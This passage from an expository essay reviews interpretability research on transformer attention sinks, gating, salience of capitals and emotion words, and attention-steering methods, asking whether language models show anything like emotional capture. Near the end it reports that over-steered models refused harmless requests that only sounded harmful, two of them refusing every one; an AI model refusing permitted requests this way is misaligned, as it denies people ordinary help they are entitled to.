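| door | 1 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| flour | 0 | 0.08 | 0.006 |
| the | 0 | 0.08 | 0.006 |

"Smoke" still has 2.72 times the weight of "door", because the marker has multiplied all four of the other weights by the same factor, about 0.075. If $\alpha_s$ is the marker's weight and $v_s$ its value vector, then

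$$\text{output with marker}=\alpha_s v_s+(1-\alpha_s)\times\text{output without marker}$$

If $v_s$ is close to zero, the head's output keeps its direction and shrinks to about a thirteenth of its length. The layer adds this output to the running vector, which therefore barely changes. Researchers call a head in this state a "no-op", the programming term for an instruction that does nothing.

The marker's value vector tends to be short. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that the first token's value vectors in Llama 3 8B were much shorter than the average for other tokens. Kobayashi and colleagues had seen the same combination of large weight and short vector with BERT's separator marker.

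But not every sink is a no-op. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of sink in transformers that process images, which look alike on a plot of attention weights. A no-op sink has a value vector less than a fifth as long as usual. A broadcast sink has a value vector of ordinary length and adds much the same vector to every position that draws on it. Setting a no-op sink's value vector to zero made little difference to the model's final vectors, while giving it an ordinary value vector disrupted them. Removing the contribution of broadcast sinks did make a difference.

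### Massive activations

A token becomes a sink when many different queries give it a high score. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how this happens to the first token in the Llama and Qwen models. The causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself, so the attention heads apply the same fixed calculation to its vector in every text. The result points in a direction that an early feed-forward block amplifies, which makes a few entries of the running vector hundreds or thousands of times larger than normal. These entries, called *massive activations*, stay that large until a block near the end cancels them.

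Before each later block, the normalising step scales the first token's vector back to a standard length. This leaves the few huge entries at a moderate size and shrinks all the others to almost nothing, including those that distinguished one word from another. The first token's key is therefore nearly the same in every text, and training can fit a head's queries to it. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B, which puts no start marker in front of its text, the first token's vector kept nearly the same direction across tasks and inputs once the massive activations had appeared.

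Sun and colleagues put every item in the vocabulary of seven models in first position, and in each model at least 98% of the items produced massive activations. "Smoke" or "flour" would almost certainly produce them at the start of a text, but normally not in the middle of a sentence. Someone looking for signs of emotion might mistake this sudden thousandfold increase in activity for something like arousal, but it depends largely on the word's position.

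### Why training produces sinks

The simplest explanation for attention sinks is that a head's weights must sum to one even when no token in range has useful information. Gu and colleagues tested this by training small language models with different versions of attention. In one version, they replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others. The share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from 18% to under 1%, and the model predicted text about as well. When they kept the sigmoid but divided the weights by their total, sinks returned in 30% of heads. The two sigmoid models differed only in that division, so the result is strong evidence that the fixed total is at least part of the cause.

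In another experiment, the researchers gave each head an extra key that belonged to no token, with a value vector fixed at zero. The sinks moved from the first token to the extra key. When they fixed a long value vector there, the sinks moved back. They conclude that a sink acts as a learned bias, a fixed quantity that a network adds to a calculation regardless of the input. The start marker suits this role because it is always there and passes on little.

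Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks also help keep the vectors at different positions distinct. Every layer averages information across positions, and repeated averaging tends to make these vectors alike. A head that attends mostly to a sink does less of this averaging. When they changed one word of a text in Gemma 7B, for instance "greatest" to "best", the vectors at other positions changed much more if they had removed the start marker. They also trained small models on texts of different lengths, and found hardly any sinks after training on 128 tokens at a time but many after training on longer texts. They suggest that sinks may be necessary for handling long contexts.

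Attention sinks are probably not necessary. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models, some of them only on predictions with at least about a thousand tokens before them. Sinks appeared in 8% to 13% of heads in two of the models trained this way, compared with 46% in the standard model, and all three predicted text equally well. They think sinks mainly help a head ignore distant text when the nearby words are enough. Barbero and colleagues disagree with them about when sinks are useful, but in both accounts a sink limits what a head brings in from elsewhere in the text.

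Training may also favour sinks that no task requires. In *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026) analyse a simplified head in which training adjusts one set of scores and the value vectors together. If one value vector starts out slightly more useful than the rest, training raises its score. The larger weight then makes that value vector change faster, which makes it more useful still. They prove that, for a standard loss function, all the weight ends up on one token, even though an even spread could also have solved the task. That token is the one with the most useful value vector, so the proof explains why attention concentrates on one token better than it explains why a no-op sink passes on so little.

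### The proof that some tasks require a sink

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) considers a head that must act only when a trigger appears. The input is a start marker followed by tokens with random content, one of which carries a trigger. At the trigger's position, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the start marker. At every other position, it must output zero. Ran-Milo proves that if a model with a single softmax layer does this almost perfectly, at every non-trigger position it almost certainly gives nearly all its attention weight to the start marker.

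The argument is by contradiction. Suppose that at some ordinary position, the head gives a substantial share of its weight to content tokens. Its output there must be zero, so those tokens must have value vectors close to zero. The vectors cannot simply cancel out, because the head must also output zero on shorter texts, where there are fewer of them to cancel. But a token has the same value vector whichever position attends to it, and at the trigger the head needs these vectors to compute the average. If they are close to zero, two texts with quite different content will produce nearly the same output. The head can avoid this only by putting its weight at ordinary positions on the start marker, which never carries content.

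For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that a sink appears in at least one layer, at one or more ordinary positions. Ran-Milo also constructs a model with ReLU attention that performs the task perfectly with no sink. ReLU attention sets negative scores to zero and does not make the weights sum to one, so a head can give every token a weight of zero. Models that Ran-Milo trained on sequences of 16 tokens behaved as the theorems predict. Heads that act on a trigger are common enough in real models for the result to matter, but the result does not show that every sink in a large model exists for this reason.

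### Models without sinks

If sinks are a way to switch a head off, a model with a better switch should not need them. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added a gate to each head:

$$\text{gated output}_i=\text{sigmoid}(x_iW^G)\odot\text{output}_i$$

The sigmoid turns the running vector $x_i$, multiplied by a learned matrix, into a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies each entry of the head's output by the corresponding number. A head can therefore reduce its output to almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the first token's average share of the attention weight fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. Rizwan and colleagues report that the gated version also did better on texts longer than those it had trained on, scoring 58.8 on a long-context test at 128,000 tokens, compared with 31.7 for the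 ungated version.

Sun and colleagues compared gates with other changes in their own 7-billion-parameter models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Change to the model | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalising step after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalising step replaced by a function that treats each entry separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
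| Gate that depends on the current running vector | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Gate that is the same for every input | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |

The changes in the second and third rows cut massive activations to a fraction of their former size, yet sinks remained, so massive activations are one way to produce a sink but not the only one. A gate must respond to the input to replace sinks, since a fixed gate left most of them in place. Sun and colleagues conclude that a sink acts as a gate that opens or closes depending on the context.

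Kim, Shin and Park (2026) found in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* that the gate weakened patterns of activity that lined up with the sinks more than it weakened others, so it does more than turn every head down evenly. They note that Qwen3-Next, a large model from Alibaba, uses such gates. According to Rizwan and colleagues, Moonshot's Kimi K3 also uses them in 24 of its 93 layers, and the other 69 replace softmax attention with an operation that needs less compute.

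Gates do not always have this effect. In Rizwan and colleagues' own models, which have only about a million parameters, adding a gate did not remove the sinks, but changing the training task removed almost all of them. In Fesser and colleagues' image models, gates eliminated the no-op sinks but increased the number of broadcast sinks. Shi and colleagues got slightly better results from Qwen3-4B by weakening its sinks without removing them. Still, large language models can predict just as well without most of their sinks, which would be surprising if sinks were central to how a model prioritizes information.

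### Sinks and the conditions for emotional capture

An attention sink does not meet the first condition for emotional capture, which is that the item bears on one of the system's own concerns. Gu and colleagues fed Llama 3 8B strings of random tokens, and 91% of its heads still had a sink on the first token, compared with 99% for ordinary text. The subject of the text made almost no difference. When they trained a model on passages whose first token they had replaced at random, sinks became more common. A sink's weight therefore cannot depend on whether the token matters to the model or to anyone else.

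The condition that the item take priority whether or not the task requires it seems easier to meet. Proofreading a recipe does not require attention to the start marker, and the sink appears without any instruction. In this respect sinks look involuntary. But the marker's large weight does not give it priority over anything else. The weight keeps the head's output small, and nothing in the reply is about the marker.

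Within a single head, the marker does displace the content tokens, whose contribution shrinks to a thirteenth. The other heads keep their own weights, though, and can go on processing the recipe. A red square or a gruesome photograph makes a person worse at a task, whereas the marker helps the model with its task. Barbero and colleagues trained a model with a start marker always in first position, and when they then left the marker out, the model's average prediction loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. This exaggerates the benefit of sinks, since the model had never had to work without the marker.

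Sinks also last, and a head can give the start marker most of its weight at both the first and the five-hundredth word of a reply. But the start marker gives the model nothing to resolve, so the weight would be just as large if the user reported that everyone was safely out of the building. The weight persists because its cause is still there, as with the jingle on the radio.

The last condition requires memory, inference and readiness to act to change together. Sinks are widespread, but they occur in calm and alarming texts alike, so they cannot account for a difference between the two. A broadcast sink sends one vector to many positions at once, rather like the signals without a message that Oatley and Johnson-Laird thought could put a whole mind into one mode. In a language model, though, the mask prevents the first token from holding any information about later ones, so a sink there could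 not broadcast that there was smoke under the door. A sink at a full stop after the smoke line could in principle, but when full stops become sinks through massive activations, the normalising step removes most of the differences between them.

### A head that leaves its sink

A head's shift away from its sink is a better candidate for capture than the sink itself. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that puts its weight on the start marker at most positions, but on the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. Among the tokens they plotted, the marker had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest, so the head goes from adding almost nothing to adding a great deal. Ran-Milo cites another example, a head that Tianyu Guo and colleagues found in Llama 2 7B. It puts its weight on the first token in text from Wikipedia but spreads it in varied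 patterns in computer code.

In the four-token example, where the marker's score is 5, "smoke" gets a weight of 0.05 if its score is 2, about 0.49 if its score is 5, and 0.95 if its score is 8. The marker's score works as a threshold around which the weight can change suddenly. Beaudoin and colleagues' filter for motives also has a threshold, which rises when the agent is busy with something urgent. Whether a head's threshold varies similarly would depend on its queries.

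If training had produced a head like the apostrophe head but triggered by any mention of danger, it would have several features of an alarm. It would be inactive by default, respond to one kind of event, and do so within a single layer without any instruction to watch for danger. Its output would go into the running vector, where every later layer could use it.

The apostrophe head has all of these features, but nobody would call its response an emotion, because nothing is at stake for the model in an apostrophe. Responding to danger instead would not give the head a concern, since a smoke detector responds to danger and has none. A researcher would still have to vary the stakes for the model while keeping the words the same.

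A head leaving its sink also displaces very little. The head was doing almost nothing there, and the other heads in its layer compute the same weights they would have computed anyway. For this to be an interruption in Simon's sense, later layers would have to use the signal and suppress the work on the recipe. The head also does not keep attending to the same object. It computes a new query at each position, and the apostrophe head returns to the marker as soon as the previous token is not an apostrophe. The head that responds to code stays active for longer, but only while there is code. By itself, then, leaving the sink could be at most the detection of a threat, which comes before capture in most theories of emotion.

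Even this step may not show up in the attention weights. In a model with gates, the head for danger could give "smoke" the same large weight throughout but pass on information from that token only when the gate opened. A researcher would then have to measure the head's output to detect the change.

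## Salient and emotional tokens

The apostrophe head shifts attention from its sink to a token that has no particular importance to people. But some tokens might draw attention weight for reasons closer to those that draw human attention, because they stand out on the page or mean something alarming.

Capital letters are the nearest thing in plain text to physical salience, but a language model doesn't see them on a page. It receives "smoke" and "SMOKE" as different tokens or sequences of tokens, each with its own learned vectors, and nothing in the architecture makes capitals stand out the way red stands out among green. If capitals draw more attention weight, the model must have learned this, presumably from text in which people used them for emphasis.

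### Capital letters

Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, tested nine language models and four models that also take images. For the language models they used multiple-choice and reading-comprehension questions and changed nothing but the case of the letters. In one version the correct answer was in capitals and everything else in lowercase. In another the answer alternated, like "sMoKe". They measured the share of attention weight that fell on the answer in the last layer, averaged over heads, after removing the start marker and the system prompt. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test:

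| Correct answer | Rest of the text | Share of weight on the answer | Questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 0.017 | 29.6% |
| Capitals | Lowercase | 0.022 | 44.4% |
| Alternating | Lowercase | 0.027 | 21.1% |
| Lowercase | Capitals | 0.017 | 29.0% |

Capitals and alternating letters drew extra weight in all seven language models that answer without writing out their reasoning first. Contrast with the surrounding text seems to matter, as it does for an odd colour. In a separate test, the researchers asked Qwen2.5 7B which word of a sentence had received its "primary focus". Its answer matched the word they had chosen in 93% of sentences when only that word was capitalised, but in 11% when the whole sentence was capitalised. But the capitals alone could explain those answers, even if the model had no access to its attention weights.

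None of this is capture, because the capitalised words were the correct answer. A pupil would also do better on an exam that printed the right option in capitals, without being distracted. Under Theeuwes's rule that a distractor should never be the target, a test of capture needs a wrong option or an irrelevant word in capitals. The last row of the table is an exception, but it doesn't meet this need either, because everything except the answer is in capitals and no single distractor stands out.

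Alternating letters look more like a distraction, because they drew the most weight and led to worse answers. Dillitzer and colleagues suggest that the odd spelling takes so much of some heads' weight that the context gets too little. In Qwen2.5 7B, one head in layer 24 gave the answer 18.9 percentage points more weight than before. But the spelling also distorts the model's representation of the word, so the model may simply have read the answer badly. At that layer, the vectors for alternating text had a cosine similarity of only 0.34 to those for normal text (1 would mean the same direction), compared with 0.50 for capitals.

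The extra weight may be partly an artefact, because unusual spellings tend to break into more tokens and the researchers added up the weights of all the tokens in the answer. Suppose "smoke" is one token with a weight of 0.02, and "sMoKe" is three tokens with a weight of 0.01 each. Each of the three has less weight than the whole word did, but their sum is 0.03. In the test with single sentences, the researchers averaged over a word's tokens instead, and alternating letters produced only a small increase. They attributed this to the shortness of the sentences, but the averaging could also have caused it.

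Two further language models, which reason at length before answering, showed almost no change in weights or accuracy. Dillitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning filters out the effect of the letters, but their data hardly support this, because they measured the attention weights before the model had written its first token, and so before any reasoning. One of the two models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, had much smaller weights on the answer to begin with. On ARC, a science test, alternating letters raised them from 0.006 to 0.010, about the same proportion as the rise from 0.061 to 0.104 in Qwen2.5 7B. Its accuracy could not fall much either, since it got only 7% of these questions right with normal spelling, well below what guessing would achieve.

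### Emotion words when emotion is the task

Researchers have looked for attention to emotional words mostly in models that classify emotions. *Structured Self-Attention Weights Encode Semantics in Sentiment Analysis*, a 2020 study, found that every head in a model trained for this task favoured strongly emotional words. One head gave 24% of its weight to very negative words, compared with about 15% for the other heads.

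In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) asked general-purpose models to name the emotion in short descriptions of events, such as "A housemate came at me with a knife", written by people who had lived through them. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, they recorded which tokens received the most attention from the last position, where the model was about to answer. In the early layers, these were mostly tokens with a grammatical role. From layer 9, they were the emotionally important words, and in the last few layers the final token received the most attention.

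These middle layers also affected the model's answer. When Tak and colleagues replaced the output of the attention heads around layer 10 with their output for a text about a different emotion, the model often named that other emotion. They found similar middle-layer effects in the other nine models they tested, but mapped the attended words only for the smallest model.

Tang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion is not External Knowledge*, looked for individual attention heads that affect the emotion a model predicts, so that they could strengthen them. They wrote 600 pairs of sentences that differed only in an emotional cue, such as "I received a delicious cake. I feel" and the same sentence with "rotten". For each head, they ran the second sentence with that head's output copied from the first and checked whether the predicted emotion moved back toward that of the first. Of the heads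 that passed, they kept those that drew most on content words in ordinary dialogues. This left 4 heads in Gemma 3 4B, 10 in Qwen3 4B and 20 in Llama 3 8B.

To find out whether these heads favour emotion words, Tang and colleagues took each turn of a dialogue that contained at least one word from a standard emotion lexicon. Let $C$ be the content words in the turn, $E$ the emotion words among them, and $S$ the 30% of content words to which the head gives the most weight. The ratio is

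$$r=\frac{|S\cap E|\,/\,|S|}{|E|\,/\,|C|}$$

If 4 of 20 content words are emotional, the base rate is 0.2. The head's top 30% is six words, and if two of those are emotional, their share is 0.33, which is 1.67 times the base rate. If a head's attention were unrelated to whether words are emotional, this ratio would average about 1.

| Heads | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
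| Selected | 1.58 | 1.37 | 1.38 |
| Random, late layers | 1.37 | 1.06 | 1.20 |
| Random, middle layers | 1.35 | 1.16 | 1.23 |
| Random, early layers | 1.22 | 1.08 | 1.09 |

The selected heads have the highest ratio in every model, but the preference is moderate. With a base rate of 20%, a ratio of 1.38 means that about 28% of the words a head attends to most are emotional. The random heads also have ratios above 1, which suggests a slight general preference for emotion words in all three models. The ratio covers only content words, so it leaves out attention to sinks. On examples that the models kept getting wrong, sinks took roughly 25% of the selected heads' weight in Gemma, 40% in Qwen and 60% in Llama.

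*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports an apparently contrary result. At the position from which the model names the emotion, the start marker received the most attention weight. Emotion words received no extra weight, and neither did the details that implied the emotion in texts without such words. The paper concludes that the emotional content had entered the running vectors earlier in processing. The results may be compatible, because a few specialised heads could prefer emotion words without affecting the overall pattern much, especially when the start marker is a large attention sink.

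In all these experiments the model had to work out an emotion, and the words that express emotion are the evidence for it. A model that gives weight to "knife" when asked how the writer felt is therefore doing its task. This preference would count as evidence of attentional capture only if it also appeared when the question was about something else. Tak and colleagues came close to testing this with a control in which they asked Llama 3.2 1B for the first word of the description instead of the emotion. They found that the late layers mattered most for that answer, but they reported no map of attended words for the question, so their results don't show whether the middle layers still favoured the emotional ones.

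### Emotional tone under factual questions

Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion is Not Just a Label*, built a set of 14,400 questions about passages from old books, divided equally among eight emotional tones and a neutral one. The model had to answer questions such as why horses without shoes could not chase guanacos (the plains were stony), but never had to name a tone. Llama 3.1 8B got 48% of the questions right for neutral passages, 36% for happy ones and 31% for angry ones.

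They then described the model's attention weights with summary statistics, such as how far the weight reached from each token and how evenly it was spread. Attention reached farthest in excited passages and stayed closer in sad and surprised ones. A classifier using only these statistics predicted a passage's emotional label with 86% accuracy. Its macro-F1, which counts every emotion equally regardless of how rare it is, was lower, at 0.75.

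This is the best evidence that emotional content alters attention weights when the question isn't about emotion, but it has several weaknesses. One is that some of the questions are about emotion, such as what civilised people find disgusting or what filled a character with fury, and answering them depends on the emotional words.

Passage length is a bigger problem. Neutral passages in the new set average 177 words, while the others average between 44 and 77. Entropy, one of the statistics, measures how evenly attention weight is spread, and its maximum grows with the number of tokens. An even spread has an entropy of 3.9 over 48 tokens and 5.2 over 177, so a classifier could pick out many neutral passages by their length. It could hardly separate anger from surprise that way, since both average 48 words.

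The labels, too, came from other models. When Reichman and colleagues asked people whether a passage mainly expressed a given emotion, the majority answer matched the models' in 58% of cases, which is low for a yes-or-no question. The classifier may have picked up features of the writing that the labelling models associate with an emotion. Accuracy may have dropped simply because the questions about angry passages were harder, since people also gave the expected answer less often for those passages (37%) than for neutral ones (47%).

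Even without these problems, a change in the spread of attention would not show capture, because it describes a whole passage and doesn't show that any particular item took priority over the question. Recipes and contracts probably produce different attention weights too, but no one would conclude from this that contracts capture the model's attention.

Putting emotional content in a separate text is a cleaner way to make it irrelevant. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed a short story, such as one about a foul smell or a pleasant picnic, before an unrelated moral choice. In clear-cut cases, unpleasant stories made Llama 3.2 3B less likely to choose the option that followed the moral rule, by more than 30 percentage points on average compared with no story. Neutral stories also made that choice less likely. Compared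 with neutral stories, the largest effect of an unpleasant story in any model was a little over 10 points, so much of the disturbance came from adding any story at all. These figures measure the models' choices, but an experimenter could record attention weights in the same design and compare the weight on the foul smell with the weight on an equally irrelevant account of getting ready for work.

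### Rarity, position and style

Even when the task doesn't involve emotion, a larger weight on "smoke" than on "flour" could have causes unrelated to danger. The emotional words in a comparison may be rarer than the neutral ones. Kobayashi and colleagues found hardly any link between rarity and attention weight in BERT, but other models may differ. Tokenizers also tend to split rare words into more tokens, which inflates any total weight summed over the whole word, as may have happened with "sMoKe".

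A token's position affects how much weight it receives because of the mask. In a text of 100 tokens, 91 positions can give weight to the tenth token and only 11 to the ninetieth, so a word near the start will tend to collect more weight in total, whatever it means. Looking only at the last position may produce the opposite bias if the head gives more weight to recent tokens. In Tang and colleagues' pairs, the emotional cue came shortly before the words "I feel", although they measured their ratio on dialogues, where cues can be anywhere. A researcher can control for position by moving the smoke line around the recipe and checking whether the extra weight moves with it.

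Style is harder to control. Excited people use exclamation marks, and frightened characters in novels speak in short sentences, so a head that tracks punctuation could appear to track fear. Rewriting the same passage in several tones removes differences of subject but not of style, because style helps convey tone. Style is easier to control with a single line, since the smoke line and the carpet line have the same punctuation and grammar.

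A researcher could insert these two lines into a recipe and ask the model either to count the ingredients or to say whether anyone is in danger. Extra weight on "smoke" would be expected when the model is asked about danger, since the word is relevant to that question. If "smoke" also received extra weight when the model was counting ingredients, that would show that the word draws attention regardless of the task. The researcher could then check whether the model's count had become less accurate.

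### Whose concerns the weights reflect

Even if "smoke" passed that test, the model might have no stake in fires. Attending to the word may simply have helped it predict text during training. When smoke turns up under a door in a story or a forum post, the next sentences are usually about the smoke, because the writer cares about it and expects readers to care. An attention head that keeps passing on information from "smoke" will help predict those sentences. The resulting weights would closely reflect human concerns, even if the model had none of its own.

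Some evidence fits this picture, though it comes from models trained on sentiment. *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* (2022) compared attention weights with people's eye movements over the same sentences. Both favoured adjectives. In one of the two sets of texts, the weights favoured negative words in negative sentences even more than people's eye movements did. This emphasis need not involve dislike, because the model had learned from labelled examples which words go with the label "negative".

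People also learn from others what is salient, so learning a priority this way does not rule out emotional capture. A child may learn from a parent's alarm that a smell of gas is dangerous, long before understanding why, and the smell will capture the child's attention from then on. But gas can hurt the child, who already wanted not to be hurt, and the parent's alarm connected the smell to that concern. For a language model, someone would first have to show that it has a concern to which "smoke" became connected.

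Accurate prediction is one candidate for a goal of the model's own, since training selects for it. It is a poor candidate because "smoke" and "two tablespoons" would each matter only as far as they help predict the next token. A better candidate is keeping users safe, a goal that a model could acquire later, when developers train it to respond well to people in trouble. That goal would operate even in tasks where nobody mentioned safety. The model's attention to smoke might then serve its own goal, even though people put that goal there. Both this explanation and borrowed salience predict a larger attention weight on "smoke", so finding one wouldn't distinguish between them.

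An experiment would need to separate a word's relevance to the model's goals from the feelings people attach to it. Anderson and colleagues made a similar separation in people with their rewarded colours. For a model, the experiment could use an invented word that people have never written about. In the first half of a conversation, the word would signal that the model was about to fail at something it had been pursuing. In the second half, the word would appear in an unrelated task. Any extra attention weight on it in that task could not come from human feelings about the word itself. It might still come from a general habit, learned from human writing, of returning to earlier sources of trouble. But if the weight dropped once the model learned that the word no longer signalled failure, that would at least link the weight to the model's current goals.

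### What a heat map can show

Researchers usually present attention weights as a heat map, a text with the heavily weighted words in darker colours. *NTUA-SLP at SemEval-2018 Task 1* (2018), an entry in a competition to detect emotions in tweets, included several. "Irritated" stood out in an angry tweet and "mourn" in a sad one, and emojis nearly always stood out. The paper treated a word's colour as a sign of its importance for the prediction. That inference is tempting, and a reader who makes it can easily go on to infer from the dark shading on "mourn" that the model was struck by grief.

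In their 2019 paper "Attention is not Explanation", Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace challenged the first step. They worked with recurrent networks that had a single layer of attention, on tasks such as judging film reviews. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, removing the words with large weights should change it most, and very different weights should give a different prediction. Neither held reliably. The weights often correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, and for many texts Jain and Wallace could construct quite different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative review, the original heat map highlighted "waste", while the altered one highlighted uninformative words, but the network's prediction stayed the same.

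Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in "Attention is not not Explanation", objecting that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately for each text while leaving the rest of the network unchanged. A network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so weights it would never produce are weak evidence of how it works. They instead trained whole networks to reach the same predictions with different attention weights. They also used the weights as a fixed guide for a simpler model. The original weights helped it more than the altered ones, so they carried information about the task. On some datasets, though, a network with equal attention weights did about as well as the normal one, so the weights could explain little there. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a prediction can have more than one explanation, so finding a second set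 of weights does not refute the first.

Both papers concluded that it depends on the task and on what one wants from an explanation. Their networks had one set of attention weights per prediction, whereas a transformer has thousands, and transformer researchers have largely turned to interventions. They copy a head's output from one text into another, as Tang and colleagues did, or block particular connections, and see how this affects the answer.

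*Lost in the Noise* (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Thinking simple sums with irrelevant information added, and found far more attention weight on the irrelevant tokens when the model answered wrongly. This weight may have caused the errors, or the model may have returned to those tokens because its reasoning had already gone wrong. *Back to the Question* (2026) tested directly whether attention to irrelevant content causes errors, using 2,323 questions that a model got wrong when irrelevant images were present. It used a mask to block attention between chosen positions. Blocking the path from the irrelevant images to the text, in layers 9 to 17 only, corrected 47% of the answers, while blocking the path from the images straight to the position that produces the answer corrected 3%.

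The images impaired the answer earlier, by changing the vectors at the words it then drew on. A heat map drawn from the answer's position could therefore have shown the model attending to the question. Similarly, the line about smoke could disrupt a count of ingredients while hardly appearing on the map, or appear as a dark patch and disrupt nothing. Blocking the attention paths out of the line would test whether it disrupts the count. If the count improved, and improved more than it did with the same blocking on a line about carpet, then the meaning of "smoke" interfered with the task through softmax attention.

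## Steering attention heads

Blocking an attention path shows how a model behaves without it. Researchers can also strengthen a path by raising the attention weights on chosen tokens while the model runs, which they call *attention steering*. Most of them do this to stop models from overlooking instructions in long texts. Steering is useful for studying attentional capture because it changes the attention weights without changing the text or the model's parameters.

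### Turning down the unmarked text

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, introduced a method called PASTA, short for "post-hoc attention steering approach". The user marks part of the prompt. In certain heads, PASTA multiplies the weight of every unmarked token by 0.01 and then divides all the weights by their new total, so that they sum to one again:

$$\alpha'_{ij}=\frac{c_j\,\alpha_{ij}}{\sum_m c_m\,\alpha_{im}}\qquad c_j=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if token } j \text{ is marked}\\ 0.01 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

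In the four-token example, "smoke", "door", "flour" and "the" had weights of 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. If the user marks "flour", its weight rises to 0.90 and the weight of "smoke" falls to 0.07. Adding 4.6 to the score of "flour" before the softmax has the same effect, since $e^{4.6}$ is about 100.

To choose the heads, Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 examples from each of four tasks and steered one head at a time. They ranked the heads by how well the model then did on each task, and kept those that ranked near the top on all four. For LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, 50 to 100 heads worked best. Steering every head made the model do worse on one of the tasks than steering none.

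In that task, the model read a short biography and had to give the person's occupation in JSON, a format other programs can read. LLaMA-7B produced valid JSON 60% of the time without marking and 97% of the time with the instruction marked. In another task, the prompt gave an old fact and a new one that replaced it, such as that someone used to play basketball professionally but now plays baseball. With the new fact marked, LLaMA-7B gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 99.6% of cases, up from 58.5%.

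Marking an instruction can also make a model neglect other parts of the prompt. In GPT-J, an even older model, it raised the share of replies in valid JSON from 29% to 92%, but the share with the correct occupation in JSON fell from 25% to 19%, apparently because the model followed the instruction at the expense of the biography.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because both models are several generations old. In *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on two of the four tasks and on a variant of the pronoun task, in which the model must replace "he" and "she" with "they". They compared PASTA with their own method, which changes the marked tokens' keys instead of the finished attention weights. Their method strengthens the part of each key that tends to differ between relevant and irrelevant text.

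| Model | New fact wins: unsteered | PASTA | Edited keys | Pronoun score: unsteered | PASTA | Edited keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 45.0 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 93.1 | 95.8 | 95.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 39.0 | 92.7 | 99.1 | 98.0 | 98.9 | 98.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 37.6 | 76.8 | 98.9 | 98.4 | 91.0 | 98.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0 | 78.4 | 98.0 | 41.3 | 67.4 | 81.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 45.3 | 68.3 | 98.9 | 93.9 | 68.5 | 97.7 |

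Steering still strongly affects which of two conflicting facts a model follows. It helps less when the model already does what the user wants, and PASTA made Gemma 3 12B much worse at changing pronouns.

### Holding an instruction at a target share

PASTA applies the same correction whether or not the model was neglecting the marked text. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, proposed a method that first checks. At each position $i$ and in each head, Spotlight adds up the weights on the marked tokens. If their share $\psi_i$ is below a target, it raises their scores:

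$$s'_{ij}=s_{ij}+\ln\frac{\psi_{\text{target}}}{\psi_i}\qquad\text{for marked tokens } j$$

Suppose the instruction has 2% of a head's weight and the target is 10%. Spotlight adds $\ln 5$, about 1.6, to the instruction's scores. This multiplies their weights by five before the softmax divides by the new total, so the instruction's share ends up at 9.3%. If the instruction already has 10%, Spotlight does nothing.

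Venkateswaran and Contractor used the 10% target in every head of every layer. PASTA's factor of 100 would have raised the same instruction's share of attention from 2% to 67%, which may be why PASTA does damage when applied to every head and Spotlight does not. They tested seven models from 2023 and 2024 on IFEval, which uses instructions such as "write in more than 400 words". On average, the models followed every instruction in 43% of prompts without steering, 44% with PASTA and 51% with Spotlight.

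Spotlight also made the effect of instructions last longer. Over a five-turn conversation, accuracy fell by 18% on average without it and by 9% with it. But Spotlight keeps a marked instruction at its target share of attention until the user removes the marking, even if the instruction no longer matters. Emotional capture, by contrast, should weaken once the matter that caused it is settled.

Too much steering can make a model follow the marked instruction even where it doesn't apply. In one test, models were instructed to refuse harmful requests, but some of the requests were harmless and only sounded harmful, such as how to "blow up" on social media. Raising Spotlight's target made models refuse more requests of both kinds. With PASTA, two of the seven models refused every harmless request. Their behavior resembles that of a frightened person who sees threats everywhere, but it was caused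 by a multiplier that someone had set too high.

### Heads that drive emotional expression

In *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (October 2025), Wang, Zhang and colleagues intervened on attention heads to control emotion directly. They gave 480 descriptions of everyday events, with no emotion words in them, to Llama 3.2 3B and told it to reply in anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust. They recorded the running vector at the last position of the prompt. For each emotion, they averaged these vectors and subtracted the average over all six emotions, which left a direction that represented replying with that emotion.

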